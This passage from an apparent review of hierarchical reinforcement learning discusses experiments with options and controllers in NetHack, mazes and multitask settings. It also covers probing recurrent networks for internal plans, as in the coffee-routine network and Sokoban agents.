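The two agents performed about equally well, though H2O2 was slightly ahead more often. H2O2 used its options, but sparingly. Across the versions tested, its controller typically made a new choice every 1.0 to 2.5 steps.

The main version stopped an option after at most seven steps. Raising the limit to 32 to encourage longer options lowered the score and made the agent use its options less. The agent spent about half of the first two billion frames pursuing goals that the lower level could not reach, which gave the lower level poor data to learn from.

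The researchers could also make options more attractive by lowering the controller's discount factor, because the controller discounts once per choice instead of once per step. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten choices and 15 steps away keeps 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of its value for the controller, but 0.9¹⁵, or 21%, for a flat agent. Lowering the discount factor increased the use of options but reduced scores. Scores may have fallen partly because a short-sighted controller explores badly.

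The lower level often ignored the goal it received from the controller unless the network was also trained to predict that goal. Avila Pires and colleagues conclude that options help only if they make the controller's problem easier than the original one.

### Billions of steps in NetHack

Small experiments may understate the benefits of hierarchy if those benefits appear only after long training. Most hierarchical agents have been too slow to test this. *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (Henaff, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2025) reports that a public version of option-critic processed 75 steps per second. At that rate, 30 billion steps would take more than 12 years. The paper's method, Scalable Option Learning (SOL), processed 43,000 steps per second, close to the 50,000 of a flat agent.

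SOL trained for 30 billion steps on NetHack, a game in which the player explores a dungeon, fights monsters and manages food and health over tens of thousands of moves. It has two sub-policies, one rewarded for gaining score and the other for gaining health. The controller learns only from the task reward, which is the game score, and chooses both which sub-policy to run and how long to run it, up to 128 steps.

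The flat baseline was an agent trained with PPO, a widely used learning algorithm. Since SOL has both a hierarchy and additional rewards, Henaff and colleagues also tested each without the other. One flat agent received a weighted sum of the score and health rewards, with weights that the researchers tuned. A hierarchical agent based on an earlier method, HiPPO, trained all its parts on the score alone. The results on NetHack were:

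| Agent | Score reward only | Score and health rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | Levelled off | Levelled off at a similar score |
| Hierarchical | Levelled off at a similar score | Clearly higher, and still rising after 30 billion steps |

The hierarchical agent with only the score reward is the closest of the four to the unaided case, and it scored no better than a flat agent even after a very large amount of training. Scores alone do not show whether its sub-policies became long-lasting or distinct from one another.

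The health reward did not help the flat agent because it applies all the time, so it discourages the agent from fighting even when a fight would be worthwhile. SOL's controller could apply it selectively. It ran the health sub-policy more often when health was low, and chose it 96% of the time when the character was inexperienced. The agent then stayed near the top of the dungeon and fought weak monsters until it was stronger. The controller learned this timing from the score alone.

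#### Duration without collapse

SOL's options also did not shrink to single steps, although nothing penalised the controller for stopping. Henaff and colleagues attribute this to the reward they give the controller for random choices. If a sub-policy is the right one for the next 16 steps, one call of 16 steps earns the same task reward as two calls of eight, apart from discounting, and the reward for randomness keeps both in use. This fits the earlier argument that return does not favour lasting sub-policies, because the choice among equally good durations here depends on another part of the training objective.

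In a small test game called TreasureDash, SOL's controller learned precisely how long to run a sub-policy. The player has 40 steps. Each piece of gold is worth one point, and leaving by a staircase is worth 20 but ends the game. Collecting gold until time runs out earns 20 points. The best plan is to collect eight pieces in 16 steps and then spend the remaining 24 walking to the stairs, for 28 points. SOL came close to 28, and its controller learned to run the gold sub-policy for 16 steps. The other agents stopped improving at 20 to 23 points.

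Much of the result here came from the sub-policies' own rewards, for which a person had chosen gold and stairs as the two things to pursue. Other agents used learned rewards, which a sub-policy earns by visiting states that show which sub-policy is acting, while one sub-policy keeps the task reward. These agents learned more slowly but reached similar final scores on TreasureDash and a second small game. In those games, rewarding sub-policies for behaving differently could replace the hand-picked rewards.

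SOL used a single network for the controller and all its sub-policies, with only 3% more parameters than the flat agent's. Separate networks therefore do not explain SOL's advantage, though they may explain part of HIRO's.

#### Mazes that need no hierarchy

Henaff and colleagues also found that flat agents, if trained for long enough, could largely solve all the standard versions of PointMaze, in which a point moves through a maze. So if a flat agent fails in a short experiment, that is weak evidence that the task needs hierarchy.

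It took a specially designed maze to show a difference between the agents. The maze is shaped like a G, and the player starts close to the goal but behind a wall. The reward is the reduction in straight-line distance to the goal, so the player has to lose reward before it can gain more. SOL succeeded about 70% of the time, and the other agents never did. SOL's options included one for moving in each of the four directions, which made it much easier to leave the starting corner.

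#### A controller that mixes rewards

*Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces* (Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2026) extends SOL by letting the controller mix rewards. The controller sets a weight for each of five rewards instead of picking one sub-policy. The rewards are for revealing new parts of the map, going back up a level, finding better armour, eating and gaining experience. A single lower policy receives the weights and tries to maximise the weighted total for as long as the controller specifies. The designer supplies the five rewards, and the controller learns when each is useful.

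The task reward was for revealing the map rather than for game score, which an agent can raise indefinitely by killing weak monsters on the first level. The researchers trained the method, HBS, for 40 billion steps with five seeds. They compared it with SOL, with a flat PPO agent, and with PPO agents that also received some of the additional rewards at fixed weights.

HBS learned more slowly at first, overtook the others at around five billion steps and finished highest. Klissarov and colleagues list faster learning as a benefit of hierarchy, but here the benefit was a better final result. HBS was also the only agent that regularly visited both main branches of the early dungeon. The plain flat agent kept going down, and never went back if it had passed the entrance to a side branch. A flat agent with a fixed reward for going up entered that branch far more often, so part of the improvement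 came from the reward.

NetHack seems likely to reward long-term planning. To test this, Matthews and colleagues varied the discount factor γ in runs of eight billion steps. An agent looks ahead roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is 100 steps for γ = 0.99 and 2,000 for γ = 0.9995. The flat agent improved steadily as γ rose to 0.9995 and collapsed at higher values, so looking ahead matters in this game. But the performance of HBS hardly changed with the controller's discount factor, and with a value close to 0.99 it still beat the flat agent at 0.9995.

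The controller's advantage therefore does not depend on looking further ahead than a flat agent. The researchers suggest it comes from exploration, because the changing weights make the agent try many kinds of behaviour. Adding more rewards generally improved HBS, which fits this explanation, but it made SOL worse.

The evidence from NetHack is less direct than that from the ant experiments. The lower policy kept a discount factor of 0.999 throughout, so the agent as a whole could still account for rewards about 1,000 steps ahead. NetHack's full set of actions also lets flat agents take some long actions, such as resting for 99 turns with a short sequence of keys. This may have reduced the need for a lasting hierarchy.

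### A benefit that cannot come from exploration

Some agents learn entirely from a fixed set of recordings and never act during training, so they cannot explore. Yet hierarchical agents have done very well in this setting too. In *Flattening Hierarchies with Policy Bootstrapping*, Zhou and Kao (2025) looked for the reason and then tried to train a flat agent to perform as well.

One study started from HIQL, a method with two policies. The upper policy proposes a subgoal on the way to a distant goal, and the lower policy, trained only on goals a limited number of steps away, chooses the actions. On a large ant maze, HIQL reached its goals about 90% of the time, while a flat agent with the same kind of value function did so 16% of the time.

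Part of the difference arises because actions are harder to compare when the goal is far away. Suppose γ is 0.99 and reaching the goal is worth 1. If one action leaves the robot 5 steps from the goal and another leaves it 6, their values differ by about 0.0095. If the distances are 200 and 201, the values differ by only 0.0013, which errors in the estimates can easily hide. A nearby subgoal restores the larger difference.

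To measure how much this mattered, Zhou and Kao trained a flat policy that judged actions by their progress towards such subgoals. It succeeded 55% of the time, so clearer comparisons closed only about half of the gap. They attribute much of the rest to the data. In a recording of a robot wandering through a maze, the next few actions are usually a reasonable way to reach the robot's position shortly afterwards, but they are much less likely to be a good way to reach a place far away.

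Their method, SAW, uses both advantages in training but produces a flat policy. It first learns a value function and a sub-policy for nearby goals. It then trains the flat policy, which sees only the current state and the final goal, to imitate what the sub-policy would do for subgoals taken from the recordings. It gives more weight to subgoals that bring the robot closer to the final goal. The weight is

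exp(β [V(w, g) − V(s, g)])

where s is the current state, w the subgoal and g the final goal. With β = 3, a subgoal that raises the value by 0.5 gets a weight of about 4.5, and one that lowers it by 0.5 gets about 0.22. A second part of the objective trains the flat policy directly on the recorded actions.

The researchers tested SAW on 20 datasets with five goals each, and compared it with published results for HIQL and several flat methods. A selection of success rates, in per cent, averaged over eight seeds:

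| Task | Flat agent with a similar value function | HIQL | SAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze | 16 | 91 | 90 |
| Ant, giant maze | 0 | 65 | 73 |
| Humanoid, large maze | 2 | 49 | 46 |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 0 | 12 | 35 |
| Robot arm with drawers, windows and buttons | 42 | 38 | 63 |

SAW scored lower than HIQL on six of the 20 datasets, by at most three points. Its largest leads over HIQL were on tasks where a robot arm moves one or two cubes (72% against 15%, and 40% against 6%), but the best of the other flat methods did about as well as SAW there. SAW also outscored HIQL in every giant maze, where HIQL's upper policy must generate good subgoals in a large space. SAW avoids this problem by taking its subgoals from the recordings.

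SAW's finished agent can do without a controller, but its training still relies heavily on breaking tasks into subgoals. SAW trains a separate sub-policy for short-range goals, over a limited number of steps that the researchers choose.

### Exploration, or scale and long tasks

The strongest evidence so far that hierarchy helps by improving exploration comes from experiments that intervened on exploration. In the four-rooms environment, options helped or hurt depending on where they sent the agent early in training. On the ant tasks, a flat agent trained partly on the hierarchical agent's experience did nearly as well as the hierarchical agent.

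The other reading is that hierarchy has further benefits that appear only in long tasks and with enough data. The experiments with recordings provide the best evidence for this, because exploration cannot explain their results and HIQL outperforms the simple flat agent by a very wide margin in the largest mazes. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) also studies learning from recordings. It separates the distance over which an agent estimates value from the distance over which its policy has to act, and tests methods that shorten one or both. Henaff and colleagues cite its results as a sign that simply scaling up flat policies has limits.

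The cause of SOL's advantage is harder to identify. Its lead on NetHack was still growing after 30 billion steps, as one would expect if hierarchy needs scale. But flat agents also failed on TreasureDash, which lasts only 40 steps. With the agents' discount factor of 0.99, a reward at the end of that task keeps two thirds of its value. The flat agents may have failed there because of poor exploration, rarely trying to collect gold first and leave later. A shadow agent trained on SOL's experience could help identify the cause, but the published comparisons do not include one.

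The two readings have similar consequences for emergence because better exploration and clearer learning signals both help while the agent is learning, and a trained flat policy can often match the result. The return does not directly reward this help. In these experiments, the designers supplied it through position goals, rewards for health or gold, or subgoals from recordings.

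## Experiments that train on many tasks or reward distinct skills

The optimal hierarchy that Solway and colleagues define depends on a distribution of tasks, because the same skill can save time on many of them. Training on many tasks might therefore produce sub-policies that training on one task does not. Other researchers have given the sub-policies their own reward, for example for being easy to tell apart.

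### A new controller for every task

Frans, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Meta Learning Shared Hierarchies*, define a good set of sub-policies as one that lets a new controller collect as much reward as possible while it learns an unfamiliar task. Their method, MLSH, shares one set of sub-policies among all tasks but trains a separate controller for each. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent draws a task at random and gives its controller fresh starting weights.
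2. During a warm-up period, only the controller learns. It treats each choice of sub-policy as a single action that lasts N steps.
3. During a joint period, the controller and the sub-policies both learn from the task reward. Each stretch of N steps updates only the sub-policy that was in charge.
4. The agent discards the controller and draws another task.

The warm-up is there because an untrained controller gives the sub-policies misleading experience. Suppose there are two possible destinations and two sub-policies. If the controller picks a sub-policy at random, each sub-policy does best by heading for the midpoint. Once the controller has learned which destination is correct, each sub-policy can specialise in one destination.

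OpenAI illustrates the benefit with a task that takes 2,000 basic actions. If each sub-policy runs for 200 steps, the controller makes only ten choices. With three sub-policies, there are 3¹⁰ (59,049) possible sequences of choices, which are far easier to search than sequences of 2,000 joint movements.

In the main demonstration, a simulated four-legged ant had to reach goals in nine different mazes. Its three sub-policies learned to move it up, right and down, although nobody had specified these directions. In another experiment, a humanoid robot practised two tasks, walking forwards upright and moving backwards under a low obstacle, then faced a new task that required one after the other. MLSH scored 14,333, a single policy that had practised the same two tasks scored 6,055, and a policy with no earlier training scored −643. The single policy with practice is the most useful comparison,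 because it had the same kind of training but no hierarchy.

The strictest test of reuse was an obstacle course with a reward only at the far corner. The ant kept sub-policies from an earlier task and trained only its controller. It scored 193, while a flat agent that started from scratch scored 0. This comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from the hierarchy and how much from the earlier training.

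#### What the designers supplied

The sub-policies' behaviour was learned, but their timing was not. Frans and colleagues set the number of sub-policies, how long each choice lasts and the whole training schedule for each kind of task:

| Tasks | Steps per episode | Steps per choice | Warm-up updates | Joint updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two possible targets | 50 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Four rooms | 100 | 25 | 20 | 30 |
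| Simulated robots | 1,000 | 200 | 20 | 40 |

They also set the controller's learning rate more than 30 times higher than that of the sub-policies.

In the task with two targets, they removed some of these aids. Without the warm-up, both sub-policies at first went to the same target, but one gradually shifted to the other target. Letting the controller choose at every step was more harmful, and the agent behaved much like a single shared policy, which always goes to one target and so earns about half the possible reward. The tasks still varied, but that was not enough without the fixed duration. The change also gave the controller 50 decisions per episode instead of five, so the agent may have failed because the controller's problem became too hard.

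#### Two sub-policies with the same target

Igl, Gambardella and colleagues (2019), in *Multitask Soft Option Learning*, reran the two-target task with the original MLSH code and got a worse result. Both sub-policies learned to reach the same target, and the agent earned about half the best possible return on new tasks. They ran MLSH with only two random seeds, which is too few to tell how often it fails this way.

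Their explanation is that sub-policies can get stuck when tasks share them. Suppose half the tasks reward reaching A and half reward reaching B, and both sub-policies go to A. If success is worth 1, the average return is 0.5. On the A tasks, the controller has no reason to prefer either sub-policy, so it uses each half the time. Suppose training then moves the second sub-policy part of the way towards B, so that it reaches neither target. The return on the A tasks falls to 0.5 and the return on the B tasks is still 0, so the average drops to 0.25 before the second sub-policy can reach B and raise it.

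Igl and colleagues avoid this problem by giving each task its own copy of every sub-policy, with a penalty for differing from a shared version. One copy can learn to reach B without harming the A tasks. The penalty then makes the controllers on the A tasks favour the sub-policy whose copies still match, so the other can specialise. A second penalty discourages stopping a sub-policy, much like a deliberation cost.

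They also compared the methods on 12 versions of a taxi task, each with a different combination of pick-up and drop-off points. An agent that solved only four of the 12 would average about −3.2, and the best possible average is about 0.5. MLSH did worse than the first figure, partly because its sub-policies run for a fixed time, while the time needed to reach a passenger varies. The agent with the penalties did well. Both trained on the same tasks, so the variety of tasks cannot explain the difference.

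The skills could also be narrow. When the researchers moved the pick-up and drop-off points by one cell, frozen options could no longer solve the tasks. Adding basic actions made the tasks solvable, but a new flat policy still learned faster.

### Learning what options should aim for

In MLSH, the controller and sub-policies all maximise the task reward. In *Discovery of Options via Meta-Learned Subgoals* (2021), Veeriah, Zahavy and colleagues instead let their agent, MODAC, learn a separate reward for each option. MODAC has a manager that chooses among options and basic actions. Only the manager receives a description of the task, so the options have to be useful for several tasks.

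Training has two loops. In the inner loop, the manager learns from the task reward, and each option's policy learns from that option's own reward. In the outer loop, the agent gathers new experience, possibly on a different task. It calculates how a small change to the option rewards and stopping rules would have changed the policies the inner loop produced, and whether the changed policies would have earned a higher task return. It then adjusts the rewards and stopping rules to increase that return. For example, if a slightly higher reward for entering the upper-left room would have produced an option that helped the manager, the agent raises that reward.

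During training, the manager also receives a switching penalty whenever an option or a basic action ends. With a penalty of 0.05, ignoring discounting, a route of ten basic actions loses half the reward for reaching the goal, while a route of two five-step options loses a tenth.

An agent with four options trained in a four-room grid with goals in three of the rooms. The options lasted 5.46 steps on average. Three of them each learned to go to a different one of those rooms, and the fourth duplicated parts of the others. The variety of tasks therefore seems to have determined which skills the agent learned.

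Veeriah and colleagues then froze the options and trained a new manager on goals the agent had not practised. The manager learned much faster than a flat agent, and faster than managers using options from MLSH or option-critic. It was not penalised for switching, but it still picked an option 56% of the time. Because each option lasted several steps, options controlled more than 85% of the robot's movements. The options were therefore useful to the manager even without pressure to use them, although their length came from the earlier training.

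The results were similar in DeepMind Lab, a set of first-person 3D environments. The agent practised in small mazes and then moved to large ones. With a switching cost of 0.03, its options lasted about 12 steps and controlled over 95% of its behaviour in the new mazes. The agent learned faster than the flat agent in all four groups of tasks and reached a higher final score in three. The main experiments did not count the 200 million frames of practice. On one group of tasks, however, the agent still outperformed the flat agent when practice was cut to 5 or 10 million frames and included in the total.

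The options also depended on the switching cost. In the grid, the researchers tried values from 0 to 0.07, and options trained at 0.05 helped new managers most. MODAC discovers subgoals that nobody specified, but its training uses varied tasks, a switching cost and options that cannot observe the task. Klissarov and colleagues point out that methods of this kind also need clear boundaries between tasks.

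### Rewarding skills that are easy to identify

A controller can starve its sub-policies of practice by not choosing them. Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity is All You Need*, avoid this by leaving out both the controller and the task reward at first. Their method, DIAYN, picks one of its skills at random at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. A second network, the discriminator, tries to guess from the current state which skill is running. The skill's reward is

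r = ln q(z | s) − ln p(z)

where q(z | s) is the probability that the discriminator gives to the correct skill z in state s, and p(z) is the probability of picking that skill. With four skills, p(z) is 0.25. If the discriminator gives the correct skill a probability of 0.8, the reward is ln(0.8/0.25), or about 1.16. If it can only guess, the reward is 0. The method also rewards random actions, which pushes the skills further apart, because a skill that acts randomly near another one is hard to identify.

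A simulated cheetah learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds and to do flips. An ant learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curve, but not to walk in a straight line. The reward favours skills that differ from one another, whether or not any task needs them. In a grid, it slightly favours dividing the states between skills along short borders, such as at a doorway.

The researchers then trained a controller on task reward to choose among the finished skills. It chose a skill every 10 steps when the cheetah had to jump hurdles, and every 100 steps when the ant had to visit five points in order. It did better than several flat agents on both tasks. The ant improved further when the discriminator received only the ant's centre of mass as input, which encouraged skills that move the body to different places. A person had to know that position would matter in order to choose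 this input.

Zhang, Yu and Xu (2021), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning by Discovering Intrinsic Options*, train the two levels at the same time. In their system, HIDIO, the controller learns from the task reward and picks a vector of numbers, u, at fixed intervals. A discriminator tries to recover u from what the worker has just done, and the main part of the worker's reward is

r = −‖f − u‖²

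where f is the discriminator's guess. If u is (0.5, −0.5) and the guess is (0.4, −0.1), the reward is −0.17. The vector has no meaning at first. It gains one as the worker learns to respond to different vectors in recognisably different ways.

HIDIO trained on one task at a time, with rare rewards, so varied tasks did not contribute to its results. It succeeded nearly 100% of the time at pushing an object with a robot arm, 60–80% at reaching a goal while avoiding a distracting object, and 30–40% at kicking a ball into a goal. HiPPO, which trains both levels on task reward, was competitive on the first task but failed on the other two. A flat agent that repeated each action for as long as HIDIO kept an option also did much worse than HIDIO, so making actions last longer was not enough to match it. Each result is an average of only three runs.

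Training both levels together mattered most on the hardest task. When the researchers trained the worker first and then froze it, the agent used its skills less effectively for kicking the ball. Someone still has to decide what makes two skills count as different by choosing the discriminator's input. The researchers tried six kinds of input, and three generally did best: the latest action with the state in which the option began, the latest action with the resulting state, and the change in state.

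### Skills from a map of the environment

Another criterion uses no reward at all. Evans and Şimşek (2023), in *Creating Multi-Level Skill Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning*, draw a graph with a node for each state and an edge for each possible move. They then group the states into clusters with many connections inside and few between them. The measure they maximise is called modularity:

Q = Σ (eᵢ − ρaᵢ²)

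Here eᵢ is the share of edges that lie entirely inside cluster i, aᵢ is the share with at least one end in it, and ρ controls how readily clusters merge. Suppose a single edge joins two groups of three fully connected states, making seven edges in total. Treating the groups as two clusters gives eᵢ = 3/7 and aᵢ = 4/7 for each. With ρ = 1, Q is about 0.20 for two clusters and 0 for one, so the groups stay separate. With ρ = 0.05, Q is about 0.82 for two clusters and 0.95 for one, so they merge.

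The procedure starts with every state in its own cluster and moves states between neighbouring clusters until Q stops rising. It then treats each cluster as a single node and repeats this. Each round produces one level of the hierarchy, with skills for moving between neighbouring clusters. The skills at one level use those at the level below. In a grid of rooms, each room became a cluster at the third level, while lower levels divided the rooms into smaller areas.

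Agents with these skills learned substantially faster than agents with other graph-based skills in five of six environments. Arranging the skills in levels also worked better than giving the agent the same skills as separate policies built from basic actions. In these experiments, however, the agents received the complete graph, and their skills were trained before the task began. In a smaller test, an agent that built the graph as it explored learned only slightly more slowly.

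Evans and Şimşek describe the hierarchy as generated without human intervention, and nobody specifies its skills or the number of levels. But they chose modularity as the measure, set ρ to 0.05 and discarded levels whose clusters averaged fewer than four states. Like this method, DIAYN and HIDIO replace a hand-written hierarchy with a hand-written criterion for a good one. This is an improvement because one criterion can produce skills in many environments, but the pressure towards hierarchy still comes from the designer.

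### Whether varied tasks are enough

So far, task variety has worked only alongside other aids. MLSH needed a fixed duration for its sub-policies, and MODAC used learned subgoals and a switching cost. A large experiment outside reinforcement learning suggests that such aids would still be needed with more tasks.

Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, trained about 20,000 networks on problems that mixed between two and 32 rules. A rule might be a weighted sum of two numbers, and each example included a label for its rule. Some networks had one module per rule and had to learn which module to use, while others received the correct assignment. Specialised modules improved performance most when there were many rules, but ordinary training was also worst at finding them in those cases. Some modules went unused while others handled several rules. Choosing the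 module from the rule label alone helped slightly. These networks did not make decisions over time, so the experiment can help show whether sub-policies become distinct, but not whether each stays in use for several steps.

Recent work has varied the number of tasks more directly, but without measuring hierarchy. *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026) trained agents on one, four or nine humanoid control tasks with the same total number of steps, and average performance rose with the number of tasks. This shows that what an agent learns on one task can help with others, but a flat agent can benefit from that too. In *Efficient Sensorimotor Learning for Open-world Robot Manipulation* (2025), skills learned from demonstrations of several tasks performed 8% better on average than skills learned from one task at a time, and a new controller could reuse them. But the robot learned by imitation, and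 a clustering step divided the demonstrations into skills.

The size of the tasks also matters. *Predictive Representations for Skill Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested options learned from a range of other tasks. These options did not speed up learning in tasks with two rooms, and they helped most in tasks with five. Even when an agent has many tasks to practise on, reusable options may not help enough to justify the extra choices they add if each task is short.

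Reuse does not always require a family of tasks, because a single game can contain enough repetition for a skill to be useful more than once. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) examined an agent called Wayfarer after 0.4% of its training, when it had seen only the first room of Montezuma's Revenge. Two of its options worked in rooms it had never visited. One moved right and down ladders, and the other moved left, using any ropes on the way. The researchers selected these options as examples, so the two options do not show how often this happens.

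None of these experiments fully tests the effect of task variety. A direct test would train the same controller and sub-policies on one, four and nine tasks, using only task reward and without fixing how long each sub-policy runs. It would then measure how long the sub-policies run, how much they differ and whether a new controller can use them.

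## Looking for hierarchy inside networks built without a controller

Designers built two levels into the hierarchical agents described so far. A single network without separate sub-policies might still develop a similar hierarchy, with some of its activity representing a subgoal and the rest producing movements. Researchers have to examine the trained network to find out, and they disagree about what would count as evidence.

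### A dispute about emergent learning

In 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind trained recurrent networks, whose internal activity carries information from one step to the next, on families of related tasks. In a typical task, the agent repeatedly chose between slot machines with unknown payout rates, and each episode had new machines. Even with its weights frozen after training, the network tried out the machines early in an episode and then settled on the best one. The researchers reported that a second learning algorithm had emerged that worked through changes in the network's activity instead of its weights.

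The 2020 online discussion that used hierarchical reinforcement learning as a comparison was about this experiment. One researcher there agreed that the network learned within an episode, but objected to treating this as new information about its internal organisation. The agent cannot observe which machine is better, so any policy that earns a high return has to depend on past results. Successful training will therefore produce this behaviour, so observing it does not show which algorithm the weights encode.

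Another participant suggested that a very simple rule might be enough, such as usually picking whatever earned the most reward over the last ten steps and occasionally picking at random. Others replied that researchers in the field have evidence of something closer to statistical inference. Behaviour can sometimes distinguish such explanations. If a machine pays out eight times in a row and then fails once, an agent that switches after every loss will try another machine, while an agent that keeps count will stay. But this test compares only rules that someone has already thought of, and many different networks could keep the same count.

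The objection applies equally to hierarchy. In the four-rooms grid, every route between rooms passes through a doorway, so a well-trained flat agent also walks from doorway to doorway. An observer could divide its path into "go to the east doorway" and "go to the goal" even if nothing in the network corresponds to either step.

### Reading a plan and then changing it

Stronger evidence comes from the network's *activations*, the numbers its units produce while it runs. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) decode a plan from the activations, watch how it forms, and then change it to see whether the agent's behaviour changes to match.

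The decoding tool is a *linear probe*. For each possible answer k, it computes a score

lₖ = wₖ · g

where g is the list of activations and wₖ a list of learned weights, and it picks the answer with the highest score. Suppose g is (0.6, 0.2), the weights for "up" are (1, 0) and those for "left" are (0, 1). The scores are 0.6 and 0.2, so the probe reads "up". Adding the weights for "left" to the activations gives (0.6, 1.2), and the probe now reads "left". If the agent also goes left, the network was probably using this information.

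A probe can succeed even if the network never uses the information the probe finds. The probe may also compute the answer itself, so Bush and colleagues compare it with one that receives the raw input instead of the activations. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, also require more than a successful probe. They call a plan "causally represented" only if a simple model can predict future actions from the activations and changing the activations changes those actions accordingly.

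For a network to count as hierarchical, the decoded quantity must also work like a controller's choice. It must pass the earlier tests of duration, difference and reuse, and changing it must change behaviour.

### Making coffee with a single network

Psychologists argued about the same issue well before deep reinforcement learning. Many of their models explained everyday routines with a hierarchy of *schemas*, in which separate units represented making coffee, adding sugar and picking up a spoon. In *Doing Without Schema Hierarchies* (2004), Botvinick and Plaut tried to reproduce such routines using one recurrent network with 50 internal units and no hierarchy.

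At each step, the network received a description of the object in view and the object in hand and produced the next action. The coffee task had four versions, because the sugar could go in before or after the cream and could come from a packet or a bowl. One version took 37 steps. The shorter tea task included the same sugar routine. After 20,000 passes through the training examples, the network completed 300 test runs without error.

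To do this, the network had to keep track of which drink it was making. After it stirred in the sugar, its input was the same in both tasks: a cup of brown liquid in view and a spoon in hand. It then had to put the spoon down and drink if it was making tea, but might still have to add the cream if it was making coffee.

Botvinick and Plaut plotted how the network's internal activity changed during the sugar routine. The activity followed nearly the same path for tea and coffee, but slightly shifted, so the network was using similar activity for the shared steps while keeping track of which drink it was making. They also trained it to serve three customers, who wanted no sugar, one spoonful and two spoonfuls. In a strict hierarchy, a single sugar unit could not vary the amount, while separate units would not capture what the routines have in common. The network learned all three orders without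 errors.

These plots show that the network's activity reflects the context. When the researchers added random noise to the recurrent connections, the network began to make mistakes resembling the slips people make when distracted, which suggests that it relied on its internal record of the context. But the noise disturbed all the activity at once, so the experiment does not show that a particular pattern of activity represents "add sugar" and can trigger that routine.

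The network also learned by reproducing correct sequences rather than from reward, like the action-predicting models in which later researchers have found subgoals. People had already organised its training sequences into subtasks. Botvinick and Plaut added a penalty for rapid changes in the network's internal activity, similar to a switching cost, but later simulations without the penalty gave equivalent results.

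Cooper and Shallice (2006), in *Hierarchical schemas and goals in the control of sequential behavior*, compared the network with their own hierarchical model, ran further simulations, and concluded that flexible behaviour requires explicit, hierarchically organised schemas and goals that actually control it. Botvinick and Plaut (2006), in *Such Stuff as Habits Are Made On*, replied that the critique mistook details of one implementation for matters of principle and underestimated what recurrent networks can do. Cooper and Shallice responded in *Structured representations in the control of behavior cannot be so easily dismissed* (2006).

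The coffee network shows that a network with no separate unit for each subtask can produce orderly, nested behaviour, so such behaviour is weak evidence of a built-in or learned controller.

### Subgoals in a network with two speeds

Han, Doya and Tani (2019), in *Self-Organization of Action Hierarchy and Compositionality by Reinforcement Learning*, trained a recurrent network on reward and intervened more precisely on its activity. A two-wheeled robot had to visit a red, a green and a blue target in that order, and it earned a reward each time it reached the correct one. Its sensors gave the distance and angle of each target and the latest reward, but not which target came next.

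The network had a lower level of 100 units, which read the sensors and drove the wheels, and a higher level of 50 units, which affected the wheels only through the lower level. Leaving out the noise that the researchers added to the units' outputs, each unit's state follows

u(t) = (1 − 1/τ) u(t − 1) + (1/τ) × input

The *time constant* τ was 2 at the lower level and 8 at the higher. Without new input, a lower unit keeps half of its value at each step and a higher unit keeps seven eighths. After eight steps, about 0.4% of the original value remains at the lower level and 34% at the higher. Each level also learned to predict the return with its own discount factor, 0.92 for the lower and 0.98 for the higher. The policy maximised only the return discounted at 0.92.

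After training, the robot succeeded in more than 95% of episodes. The higher level went through much the same sequence of activity each time, even when the targets were in different places. On a similarity score where 1 means identical activity, the higher level averaged 0.95 and the lower level 0.81.

Han and colleagues then picked one trained agent at random and recorded its average higher-level activity on the way to each target. When they held the higher level at one of these averages, the robot headed for the corresponding target from various starting positions. Holding the lower level fixed produced only a constant movement. The higher-level activity therefore worked much like a controller's choice, though nobody had designed a list of choices.

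The researchers also tested reuse by changing the required order, first to green–blue–red and then to blue–green–red. The agent learned the new orders much faster than the first one. In a stricter test, they froze the lower level for the last change, and the agent still learned effectively. A single-level LSTM (a common type of recurrent network) with about as many parameters learned the first order well but did worse than the two-level network on the later ones.

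However, the results depended on the two speeds. Swapping the discount factors between the levels reduced performance considerably, and swapping the time constants reduced it even more. Medium values at both levels also worked poorly. A slow higher level is similar to a loosely fixed duration for each subgoal, because it makes it hard to change subgoals quickly. The rewards also helped by marking the three targets as places worth reaching.

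The objection from the 2020 discussion applies here too. The robot cannot sense which target comes next, so any successful network, including the LSTM, has to store that information. Its presence in the activity is therefore unsurprising. The more interesting results are that training placed it mainly in the slow level, separate from the details of movement, and that this arrangement helped the agent learn new target orders.

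### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. Unlike the robot, the player sees the whole board, so an optimal policy can choose each move from the current board without remembering a plan. Finding an internal plan in an agent is therefore more informative here than finding a memory that the task requires.

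The agents in both studies used a network design called DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM). It has three recurrent layers that run three times before each move. Its activations form a grid that matches the board, so every square has its own set of numbers. The agents learned from reward, without a controller, sub-policies or a separate model of the game.

#### Redirecting the plan

For each square, Bush and colleagues trained one probe to decode the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another to decode the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either probe could also output "never". The probes used only the 32 activations for that square and did far better than probes that received the board itself. The decoded directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, which grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. When the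 researchers made the agent stand still for five steps, the decoded plan more closely matched the agent's later actions.

To test whether the plans mattered, they built levels with a short and a long route. The agent normally took the short one. They changed its activations so that the probe read "never" along the short route and pointed towards the start of the long one. The table shows how often, in per cent, the agent then solved the level by the long route:

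| Intervention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path, trained probe | 94.6 | 90.1 | 98.8 |
| Agent's path, random probe | 33.7 | 29.8 | 27.8 |
| Box's path, trained probe | 56.2 | 72.7 | 80.6 |
| Box's path, random probe | 31.5 | 30.9 | 4.1 |

The plans influence behaviour over many moves. They also became easier to decode around the point in training when the agent began to benefit from extra time to think.

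#### Which box comes next

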